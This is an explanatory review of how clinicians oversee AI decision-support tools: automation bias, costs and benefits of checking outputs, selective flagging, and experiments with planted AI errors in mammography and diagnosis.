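# Should clinicians check every AI recommendation? Reliance, selective flagging and oversight in clinical decision support

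## What is the problem with checking every AI recommendation?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Developers built the first such systems more than 40 years ago, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). AHRQ's *Clinical Decision Support (CDS)* page lists order sets and summary dashboards alongside tools that draw on large amounts of patient data to help with diagnosis and treatment. Many of the newer tools use machine learning to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, mark a suspicious spot on a scan or draft a reply to a patient's message. Hospitals usually require a clinician to review these tools' output before it takes effect, an arrangement known as "human in the loop".

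*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) gives an example of this problem. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and finds a nodule that she judges to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious of cancer. If she accepts the tool's output, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool then turns out to be right, the patient's cancer is diagnosed late and the endocrinologist may be liable.

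She could check the output properly by scanning the nodule again, going through its features one by one, and perhaps asking a colleague to look. But she has just done that examination, so she would be repeating her own work. Or she could glance at the flag and click. A glance will catch an absurd output, such as a report on the wrong patient, but it is unlikely to catch a plausible error, which is what the patient needs protection from. *Understanding the AI Wave*, an AHRQ brief (Biro and Salvador, 2025), describes the same dilemma in terms of trust. Clinicians who trust a tool too much save the most time but are the least likely to catch its mistakes, while those who trust it too little may review every decision and gain nothing.

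Verification means checking an output against the patient's data before acting on it, and the verification burden is the time and attention this takes. Much of that burden is clerical. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (2026) describes how, when software labels a patient "high risk" for deterioration, the clinician often has to look up the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether she agrees, even when her own assessment was already clear. Text generators add another difficulty, which *Generative AI Needs a Pilot* calls a "verification tax". A fluent draft looks finished even when something is missing, so the reader can find the omission only by going back to the record. Studies need to measure how much time and attention checking takes, and when that exceeds what the AI saves.

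Cursory checking has many critics. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter warned in JAMA in 2024 against relying on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe. In *Who's really in the loop?* (Lancet, 2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that review often becomes cursory approval under time pressure and institutional constraints, making the oversight symbolic. One doctor interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* predicted, "I simply wouldn't check it anymore." These opinions and predictions don't establish how many errors clinicians miss.

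### Four ways to divide the work

"Checking every output" means different things depending on what the software does and when the clinician sees it.

When the software acts as an adviser, it shows its output while the clinician is deciding, and she makes the decision. The thyroid tool works this way. Another example is what *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) calls a concurrent overlay, which displays marks on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) as the radiologist reads it. To check the output, the clinician weighs each mark or score against what she can see for herself.

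Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The software can replace one of them as an independent second reader. If the radiologist and the software disagree, another radiologist can arbitrate. A simpler rule skips arbitration and recalls the woman if either reading is positive. Arbitration directs human effort to the disagreements, so errors that both the radiologist and the software make are not caught.

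In triage, the software determines which cases get human attention, how soon, or how much of it. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* covers the mildest version, which only reorders the queue so that radiologists read urgent scans earlier. Stronger versions in breast screening close the lowest-risk mammograms as normal with no human reader, and some also recall the highest-risk women automatically. Other programmes keep a human reader for every mammogram and add a second only where the score is high. Outside imaging, triage software now screens medication orders for hospital pharmacists and in some places suppresses alerts that it scores as low-risk. *When Silence Signals Safety* warns that a pharmacist may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that the order is correct.

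Standalone AI produces an output that takes effect without a clinician checking that case. "Autonomous" is the more common word, but it is a slippery one. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes with which American doctors bill for their services, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the responsible panel revised in May 2026, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Assistive software supplies relevant data without an interpretation. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score, and still leaves the conclusion to the doctor. Autonomous software reaches a conclusion by itself, at one of three levels:

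- At Level I it recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must decide whether to implement it.
- At Level II it gives the physician a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before the action happens, for example through an alert.
- At Level III it starts the action by itself and continues unless a physician intervenes. Physicians review its performance, typically over many interventions.

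A Level I product is therefore labelled "autonomous" even though a person still approves every case. Only products at Level II or above can go ahead with an action because nobody objected.

The boundaries between the four arrangements are not firm. A triage system that closes normal mammograms unread is standalone AI for those women, but not for women whose scans go to a radiologist. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, group advisers with second readers, keep triage separate, and add a "propose-and-verify" mode in which the software drafts a note, a billing code or a report and a person corrects it and signs it off. That mode deserves attention because the clinician may never form her own answer, whereas the endocrinologist had a judgement to compare with the flag.

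### Following and overriding

Trust is an attitude towards the system, and reliance is the behaviour that comes from it. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, takes this distinction from earlier research on automation. Calibrated reliance, or appropriate reliance, means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Because the AI can be right or wrong and the clinician can follow or override it, there are four possible outcomes. Their names in the table come from *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a study outside medicine, and the examples apply them to the suspicious thyroid nodule.

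| | The AI is right: the nodule is cancer | The AI is wrong: the nodule is a harmless cyst |
|---|---|---|
| **The clinician follows the AI** | Appropriate acceptance: a biopsy finds the cancer | Overreliance: the patient has a needless biopsy |
| **The clinician overrides the AI** | Underreliance: the diagnosis comes late | Appropriate rejection: the patient avoids a needless biopsy |

The endocrinologist doesn't know whether the tool is right in a given case. If she always followed it, she would never underrely on it but would repeat all of its errors, while always overriding it would avoid those errors but reject its correct answers. To do better than either, she needs information that helps her distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, such as the images, the patient's history, or knowledge of where this tool tends to fail. She gets that information through verification. Becoming more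 sceptical in general is no substitute, because she would override more correct outputs as well as more incorrect ones.

Agreement is also weaker evidence of reliance than it looks. A clinician who would have reached the same answer without the software has not relied on it, but she is still counted in the top row of the table.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes two kinds of error that result: errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because nothing prompted her. A radiologist might, for example, miss a tumour that the AI overlay left unmarked. High workload, complex tasks and time pressure make the bias more likely, and clinics with these conditions also have the most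 to gain from a tool that saves time.

How often a clinician faces a wrong output depends on the tool's accuracy, for which medicine has standard measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test leaves unflagged.
- Recall rate is the share of all screened people whom the programme calls back for further tests.

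An invented example shows how prevalence, sensitivity and specificity affect checking. Sossavi and colleagues put the typical prevalence of breast cancer in European programmes that screen every two years at 0.5%, so 10,000 screens contain about 50 cancers. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96%. It flags 45 of the 50 women with cancer and 398 of the 9,950 without. If the programme called back every flagged woman, its recall rate would be 4.4%. Only about one flag in ten is correct, so a radiologist who examines the flags will correctly override most of them. The other 9,557 mammograms contain five missed cancers. A radiologist who rereads them all must examine roughly 1,900 for each cancer, and might still miss it. A rule that every output needs the same check ignores this difference between flagged and unflagged mammograms.

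### What the tool is for

Whether checking every recommendation defeats the purpose of an AI tool depends on why the hospital bought it. Clinicians who took part in *Exploring the social dimensions of AI integration in healthcare* said that AI can speed up their work and detect things they might overlook, but they also wanted human experts to verify the results. Another purpose is to extend care to places where clinicians are scarce. *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound*, a review, presents automated advice on biopsy and follow-up as a way to help clinicians without training in thyroid imaging, especially in poorly resourced primary care. It also states that licensed professionals must confirm every final diagnosis and treatment decision.

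Checking every recommendation does the least harm when the tool is meant to catch what the clinician misses. A radiologist, for example, reads the scan anyway, so the extra work is judging marks she would not have made herself. False marks waste some of her time, but she can check every mark and still use the tool to find what she missed.

When an AI tool is meant to save clinicians time, fully checking every recommendation restores the work it was supposed to remove. The same mammography software can be used with or without this aim. As an overlay, it gives the radiologist another chance to notice a tumour. When it replaces a second radiologist, it is meant to reduce the number of human readings, and requiring a second radiologist to verify each of its readings would cancel that reduction.

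When an AI tool is meant to extend care to places that lack specialists, checking its recommendations requires the specialists who are missing. A primary care doctor without training in thyroid imaging can approve a recommendation for biopsy but can hardly verify it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a broader version of this argument from the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who says that rushed care, which is most common in less funded settings, leaves little room for careful oversight. For now, he wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, supported by training and ongoing monitoring. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate some systems as independent tools that can work without constant supervision. Those systems would have to meet a much higher standard than they do now, since nobody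 downstream would be there to catch their errors.

Research on teams of clinicians and AI has focused on accuracy. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies, 88 of them on diagnostic interpretation. Of the 73 diagnostic studies with a quantifiable outcome, 39 used accuracy as their main measure and nine used time or efficiency. Most of the 140 studies reported benefits from adding AI, but a gain in accuracy is not evidence that a tool saves time when clinicians check its recommendations.

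### From making decisions to reviewing them

Biro and Salvador describe a change in the clinician's job "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". A doctor who once worked out a diagnosis or wrote a message from scratch now accepts, rejects or revises one produced by AI. The AHRQ brief calls this role the "final filter". It works if people review AI output effectively and consistently, which Biro and Salvador note does not always happen.

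Clinicians may struggle to check every AI recommendation carefully, for several psychological reasons. People monitor a system poorly when it is usually right, so they can become less alert to a reliable tool's rare errors (automation complacency). A plausible suggestion also makes less obvious diagnoses harder to think of, and people examine an output less closely when it matches what they already suspect. Had the thyroid tool agreed that the nodule was a cyst, the endocrinologist would have had little reason to look again, and both could have been wrong. A policy of checking everything has to include cases where the clinician and the tool agree, which is when a second look feels most pointless.

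Clinicians who use AI may also get worse at checking it. A radiologist who always reads scans with AI may gradually become less able to read them without it, and she needs that skill to check the AI's work. People also remember information better when they produce it themselves, so a doctor whose software writes her notes may remember less about the patient when she checks them.

Aviation went through a similar change in the 1970s and 1980s, when pilots began monitoring autopilots and stepping in when needed. The AHRQ brief lists the new errors that followed, including missed warnings, excessive trust and a loss of manual skill, and credits research, redesign and training with reducing them. The parallel is encouraging but limited, because a pilot's instruments can show within moments that something has gone wrong, while an endocrinologist who overrides a cancer warning may not learn for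 months, if ever, whether she was right. That makes it much harder to learn from experience when to trust the tool.

Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and his co-authors object to leaving this learning to individual doctors. In a viewpoint that Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) summarises, they argue that doctors must rely on AI to reduce errors and are also responsible for knowing when to override it. Myers quotes a typical complaint: "Sometimes it's right and sometimes it's wrong, and I don't know when or why." They want health care organisations to track where a tool's advice has worked and where it has failed, share the results with doctors, and let them practise in simulations. A commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which Duke Health's *Comment* outlines, sets four conditions for human oversight to protect patients: the clinician must know the system, have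 time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them, and be able to intervene. The endocrinologist meets the last two because she can refuse the biopsy, but she may well lack the time to assess the recommendation and not know why the tool flagged the nodule.

Pranav Rajpurkar describes radiologists as "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". In an editorial reported in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, he and Eric Topol propose that AI and doctors divide the work instead of going over the same material together. The software might prepare the clinical context before the radiologist interprets the scan, or the radiologist might read first and leave the report to the software. In their boldest model, AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals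 to test these models in pilots that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

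## When does checking an output cost more than it saves?

A hospital that wants to divide cases between clinicians and AI, as Rajpurkar and Topol propose, has to decide which outputs are worth a clinician's time. A check is worth making when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the cost of making it. That depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that the output is wrong.
- d is the chance that the check catches the error, if there is one.
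- H is the harm avoided when the check catches an error.
- c is the cost of the check.

If nobody checks, the average harm per output is p × H. If a clinician checks, she pays c every time and some errors still get past her, so the average cost is c + p × (1 − d) × H. The second figure is lower than the first, and the check pays for itself, when

p × d × H > c

H and c have to be in the same unit. Minutes of work are convenient, although converting a patient's injury into minutes requires judgement rather than a formula. Suppose a tool is wrong 4% of the time and a two-minute check catches 60% of its errors. On average, a clinician has to check about 42 outputs to catch one error, which takes about 83 minutes. Checking is worthwhile if catching an error avoids more than 83 minutes' worth of harm. That is probably true of an error that would lead to a needless biopsy, but it isn't true of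 a clumsy sentence in a letter.

H is a little smaller than the full harm of an error, because someone still has to correct the errors a check finds. c includes clerical work as well as reading time. According to *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, clinicians in some organisations feel they have to explain more when they ignore the AI's guidance than when they follow it. Checks in those organisations therefore take the most work when they find an error.

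The same reasoning applies to how thoroughly a clinician should check. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical paper about chains of AI programs, compares each level of checking with the level below it. The deeper check is worthwhile only if the additional errors it catches justify the additional effort. Suppose a tool is wrong 4% of the time, and two minutes of checking catches 60% of its errors while four minutes catches 85%. The first two minutes catch 2.4 errors per 100 outputs, so they are worthwhile if each error would cause more than about 83 minutes of harm. The next two minutes catch only one more error per 100 outputs, so they are worthwhile only if each error would cause more than 200 minutes of harm.

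### The cost of overriding a correct output

So far the rule assumes that a check can only help. But a clinician who checks may also reject a correct output, and then the patient is worse off than if she had never looked. Let f be the chance that she overrides an output that is correct, and K the harm when she does. Checking is then worthwhile when

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × f × K

Most outputs of a decent tool are correct, so even a small f can cancel the benefit of checking. In 1,000 outputs with 40 errors, the two-minute check catches 24. If the clinician also overrides 2% of the 960 correct outputs, she introduces 19 new errors. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, 2,000 minutes of checking produce a net gain of about five cases. At 2.5% she introduces 24 errors, as many as she catches, and the check would be pointless even if it took no time. A more accurate tool lowers this threshold.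 With 10 errors per 1,000 instead of 40, wrongly overriding 0.6% of the correct outputs is enough to cancel the benefit.

In at least one experiment, physicians who checked an AI's diagnoses made them worse more often than they improved them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google system called g-AMIE on 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. The system interviewed the patient by text, then wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviewed both, could edit them, and decided whether to send the message. Other physicians rated the diagnoses before and after the edits, and found that the edits improved the diagnosis in four cases and made it worse in 13.

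On diagnosis alone, then, the review did more harm than good, even without counting the time it took. There are reasons for caution, however, since the reviewers had no training in the task, some of the "worse" edits may be disagreements between physicians, and diagnoses that start out good have more room to get worse than to improve. The physicians also consistently corrected details that the system had made up, and their edits improved the advice on follow-up.

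### When is a tool good enough to leave unchecked?

Rearranging the first rule shows that checking isn't worthwhile when the error rate is below c ÷ (d × H). *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint on AI and office work, calculates this threshold for someone who can choose how long to keep looking. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to undo if nobody finds it. At the start of the check, each minute of looking finds about a fifth of the errors, and each error found saves 590 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong.

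In this model, a checker who knows the tool's error rate searches until the remaining errors are down to 0.85%, then stops because further searching isn't worth her time. If the vendor improves the tool from 10% errors to 5%, she stops sooner and just as many errors get through. The better tool saves time but doesn't make the checked work more accurate until its own error rate falls below 0.85%. The exact result depends on how quickly errors turn up during a search, and Lijo shows that it holds only roughly under other assumptions. Even so, a more accurate tool may not make a checked workflow safer.

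Overestimating a tool's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. With the same numbers, if the tool is wrong more than 8.5% of the time, a checker who believes it is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes per output, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. A checker who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about seven minutes. A hospital that is unsure of a tool's error rate should therefore err on the side of checking.

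A hospital also can't know the error rate without checking. Lijo calculates that someone has to check 352 outputs of that kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. Even this is optimistic for clinical use, because it assumes that the person checking notices every error. If clinicians miss 40% of errors, finding none in 352 outputs is much weaker evidence that the rate is that low.

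People do seem to weigh effort against benefit when deciding how carefully to check. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reports experiments outside medicine in which overreliance fell when a correct answer earned a bigger bonus, and rose when the AI's explanation took more effort to understand. Vasconcelos concludes that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice". In a clinic, however, the clinician bears most of c, while the patient bears most of H. A clinician who thinks only of her own workload will check too little, and one who fears being sued may keep checking long after it stops helping the patient.

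### Comparing ways to check 1,000 outputs

In an illustrative case, a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 40 are wrong. Without the tool, a clinician needs five minutes per case, or 5,000 minutes. With it, she could spend two minutes on every output and catch 60% of the errors. Or the tool could flag 200 outputs as doubtful, and she could spend four minutes on each, catch 85% of the errors among them, and leave the other 800 unchecked.

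| Policy | Clinician time (minutes) | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Check everything for 2 minutes | 2,000 | 24 | 16 |
| Check only the 200 flagged outputs for 4 minutes; they hold 28 errors | 800 | 24 | 16 |
| The same, but they hold only 20 errors | 800 | 17 | 23 |
| Check flagged outputs (28 errors) for 4 minutes and the rest for 2 | 2,400 | 31 | 9 |
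| Check everything for 4 minutes | 4,000 | 34 | 6 |

When the flagged outputs hold 28 of the 40 errors, selective flagging misses about as many errors as checking everything quickly and takes 40% as long. But 12 of the 16 errors it misses are in outputs that no clinician opened, so checking the flagged outputs more carefully would not find them.

The result depends on the quality of the flags. If they include only half of the errors, the clinician misses 23 instead of 16. She still saves 1,200 minutes compared with checking everything quickly, or about 170 minutes for each additional missed error. Saving nearly three hours would justify missing a wrong billing code but not a cancer. The clinician also misses 23 errors if the flags include 28 errors but she catches only 60% of those instead of 85%. So the policy needs both good flags and clinicians who use the extra two minutes well.

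A flagged share of 20% may be hard to achieve. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much a person would need to review when AI models did financial services document work, mostly with synthetic documents. When the models gave no indication of confidence, a reviewer had to check everything. When the models had to cite their sources and state how confident they were, reviewing the least confident 49% was enough to keep remaining errors within 1% in 17 of 20 set-ups. In the other three, remaining errors exceeded 1%, even though Ahuja had set the cut-offs on a separate half of the cases, as a hospital would during a pilot.

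Applying the break-even rule separately to flagged and unflagged outputs gives a better policy than choosing between checking everything and checking only the flagged outputs. With good flags, 14% of the flagged outputs are wrong, and the four-minute check is worthwhile if an error does more than about 34 minutes of harm. Only 1.5% of the unflagged outputs are wrong, so even the two-minute check is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 220 minutes of harm. Extending that check to four minutes is worthwhile only above about 530 minutes. A hospital that puts the harm of an error at 100 minutes should check only the flagged outputs. At 300 minutes, it should check those carefully and the rest quickly, as in the fifth row of the table. At 600 minutes or more, it should check everything carefully, and the tool then saves only one minute in five.

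Whether any of this beats working without the tool depends on how many errors the clinician makes unaided, which evaluations of AI often leave out. If she would get 20 of the 1,000 cases wrong, checking every output quickly is both faster and more accurate than not having the tool. If she would get only 10 wrong, the tool saves 3,000 minutes but adds six errors. Lijo divides the minutes saved by the number of extra errors to get the "break-even defect cost", which here is 500 minutes per error. The tool is worth having if avoiding one error is worth less than 500 minutes of the clinician's time.

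Checking every output also limits the speed-up, however accurate the tool becomes. If each check takes two minutes, a five-minute task can go at most two and a half times as fast.

### Why some outputs are easier to check than others

When software marks a lesion on a scan, the radiologist can look at that spot and decide whether she agrees. When it cites a passage in the patient's record, the clinician can open the passage and see whether it supports the software's statement. In both cases, the clinician compares the output with one piece of evidence that the software has already located.

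Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that an AI's explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. This would account for the disappointing results of many experiments with explanations. For instance, a coloured map of the image may show the endocrinologist which part of the nodule influenced the software without helping her judge whether the nodule is malignant. Fok also argues that for most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

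When software marks lesions on an image, a radiologist can dismiss a false mark in seconds, but she has to read the whole image to find out whether the software overlooked a tumour. Citations in a summary have the same limitation. They can show that each sentence has a source, but not what the summary left out.

Other outputs are hard to confirm or refute. Suppose a tool estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of deteriorating within two days. The clinician can confirm that the tool used the right blood pressure and the latest blood tests, but the record contains no correct answer to compare with the 30%. To check it, she has to estimate the risk herself, which is the task she hoped to hand over. Waiting doesn't settle it either, because the patient could stay well whether the risk was 30% or 3%.

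*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of when to hand work to AI, describes how checking takes more effort as it becomes more thorough. The first checks deal with obvious errors. Going further means recomputing the answer independently, cross-checking it against outside sources or consulting an expert. A quick look may therefore take little effort for almost any output, but for some outputs it catches very little.

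Checking a summary of a long record can take a long time, because finding an omission means going back to the record. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read simulated primary care records before summarising them, while GPT-4 took 16 seconds to produce its summary.

*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study of clinicians' accounts of this work, describes a clinician in a rehabilitation unit who received an AI-written discharge summary from another hospital. The summary was well written and listed the medicines the patient had started, but it didn't explain why the doctors had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers or state whether the patient, who was on an anticonvulsant, had actually had a seizure. The clinician needed the reasons for the medicines, since the medication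 record already contained the list. Someone would have to reconstruct those reasons from the original notes, and only a reader who knew to expect them would notice they were missing.

Two small evaluations suggest that these problems cancel much of the expected benefit. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a pilot study, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of the summaries and found 45% insufficiently thorough. The pilot did not clearly show that the summaries reduced mental effort. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* timed physicians as they answered questions about a patient's chart, and access to a summary didn't save them a significant amount of time. Some stopped using the summaries after noticing what they took to be minor inaccuracies. Even so, 87.5% of the physicians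 said that the tool would make them faster in practice. They may be right, since clinicians return to the same chart many times and the test covered only one visit, but the mismatch with the measured times makes clinicians' impressions weak evidence of time saved.

Ahuja concludes from the financial documents that a tool is worthwhile even if people review all its output, as long as checking takes much less work than producing. Software that copies fixed fields out of a form meets this condition, but a tool whose output takes nearly as much work to check as the decision itself does not. The same probably holds in medicine. A hospital could sensibly require clinicians to check every drug dose that software extracts with a link to its source, but would gain little from requiring the same for a prognosis.

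### How long does checking take in practice?

Few studies have timed checking on its own. HealthManagement (2026), a trade magazine, divides checking into noticing a possible error, judging how serious it is, and correcting it. It says that nobody has yet published a direct measurement of this burden in clinical settings. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review from August 2026, says it is unclear whether AI reduces clinicians' mental effort or moves it from writing to verifying. Most available evidence compares how long a whole task takes with and without AI.

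Two early trials of GPT-4, now mainly of historical interest, timed physicians with and without it, but neither required anyone to verify its answers. In 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median time per case was 519 seconds with GPT-4 and 565 without. After adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 were 82 seconds faster, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower, so the trial didn't establish a saving. Access didn't measurably improve the physicians' scores either, although GPT-4 alone scored well above them, as the later review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* asked physicians how they would treat patients. Those with GPT-4 took about 119 seconds longer per case. They also scored 6.5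 percentage points higher, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, so the extra time may have been well spent.

AI scribes, which draft notes from a recording of the visit, have been studied on a larger scale. HealthManagement reports a study of 8,581 clinicians in five American health systems. Adopting a scribe was associated with 13.4 fewer minutes per day in the electronic record, but no significant fall in after-hours work. HealthManagement suggests that checking the notes took up some of the time saved. The clinicians may just as well have used that time for other work, and the study, as HealthManagement describes it, doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

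Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at full review in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*. Their software drafts reports for patients with chronic diseases on how well they are keeping to their treatment, a job that usually takes a physician at least 15 minutes. To make checking easy, they put each section of text next to a chart of the relevant data, on a single page, and let the physician edit any sentence in place.

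Three physicians reviewed 24 of these draft reports. They rated the drafts 4.86 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant equal to their usual handwritten reports, and changed only 8.3% of the content on average. They found one minor problem and nothing that endangered a patient. But they rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 on average, where 5 meant no change. One physician felt that the tool saved a little effort, one felt no difference, and one felt that it made things worse. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox", in which the physicians verified everything, however good the drafts were, because they were responsible for the reports.

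The study is small, and its claim that review took as long as writing rests on three people's ratings rather than measured times. If physicians tend to overestimate the time that AI saves them, as those with the chart summaries may have, the lack of a perceived saving is even more discouraging.

The physicians' caution is also less paradoxical than it looks, because finding no dangerous errors in 24 reports is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a dangerous-error rate as high as 12%. Under the break-even rule, physicians would check everything from a new tool with so short a record. Their caution would be paradoxical if they still reread every line after several hundred reports without a dangerous error.

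Vedadi and colleagues found that physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's work needed about 40% less time than physicians who conducted full consultations by text, because the software does the interview, which is the long part. Even with this saving, a physician who reviewed every case could see at most about 1.7 times as many patients.

The comparison has weaknesses. The times for full consultations come from an earlier study, so physicians were not randomly assigned to review or consult. Typing to an actor is also slower than talking to a patient, which probably makes the saving look larger than it would be in a clinic. The physicians described reviewing as hard work. They took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's notes than notes by nurse practitioners, physician assistants and less experienced physicians, probably because its notes were longer. Google funded the study, and its employees designed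 and ran it.

In mammography, the potential saving is limited for a different reason: radiologists already work very fast. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated the time saved if AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read every mammogram in Norway's screening programme. They calculated this from the programme's 2024 records, and no centre changed its practice. The median reading took 25 seconds. Even when Hovda and colleagues assumed a full minute to be safe, all the screen-reading in the country added up to 6.5 years of full-time work. Replacing one reader would cut that to 3.3 years, or from 9% to 4.5% of the radiologists' total workload.

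Checking the AI's readings would cancel this saving, because a clinician reads a mammogram in a median of 25 seconds and could hardly check the AI's reading any faster.

False alarms could also use up the time that AI saves. A radiologist spends about an hour on each woman recalled, the time assumed for 60 readings. Norway recalled 3.2% of the women it screened in 2024. Hovda and colleagues calculate that a rise to 5.5% would add 4.6 years of work, more than the 3.3 that AI saves. On their figures, if nothing else changed, the break-even recall rate would be about 4.9%. If each reading takes only 41 seconds, the measured average, AI saves less time and the break-even rate falls to about 4.3%. These calculations count only radiologists' time, and some of the additional recalls would find cancers. Hovda and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers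 rather than saving time.

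## Do clinicians who check every output catch the errors?

The value of a check depends on d, the chance that it catches an error. The worked examples assumed that d was 60%, but a hospital can't easily measure the real figure because it doesn't know which outputs are wrong. Researchers instead take cases whose answers they already know, attach wrong AI advice to some of them, and count how often clinicians accept it. In most of these experiments, clinicians accepted much of the wrong advice even when they could have checked it.

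### Experiments with planted errors

In the best-known example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

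These radiologists had the image in front of them and their only task was to judge it, yet the very experienced ones reached the correct answer in fewer than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. Some of the misses may have been close calls, since the boundaries between neighbouring BI-RADS categories are not sharp. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats findings from simulated reading experiments like this one as a "signal", its term for results that need confirmation from stronger designs. The same review reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer (an error of omission).

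In a 2023 JAMA study, Jabbour's team compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered accuracy to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. When the model also explained its predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The team concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI.

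In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether flawed AI advice affected physicians trained in how AI works. As NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes the trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, running the older GPT-4o model, whenever they wanted. The physicians were randomly assigned to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Under the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders didn't know which group a physician belonged to.

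Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, the trial is good evidence that the errors caused the lower scores. It doesn't show that flawed advice was worse than no advice, because both groups had access to ChatGPT. The physicians given planted errors saw a wrong answer and also lost the help of a correct one. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated these two effects.

### Would the clinician have made the same mistake anyway?

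A clinician can agree with a wrong AI suggestion without relying on it, because some cases mislead both people and software. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides a way to estimate how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, all chosen to be difficult. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and listed likely diagnoses, which the physicians could see in 140 consultations but not in the other 120. No errors were planted, but the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations (38%).

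Physicians' first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when the suggestion was displayed and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. A study that displayed every suggestion would have counted all 29 matches as overreliance, although many of those physicians would probably have made the same mistake unprompted. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, displaying a wrong suggestion raised agreement with it by 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37), so the true effect could be nothing or very large.

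The 40% figure suggests that even a physician who ignored the AI and worked out her own answer would miss a large share of its errors in hard cases, because she would reach the same wrong answer. She can't catch those errors by being more vigilant, but she might with new information, such as a blood test or the opinion of a colleague with different expertise.

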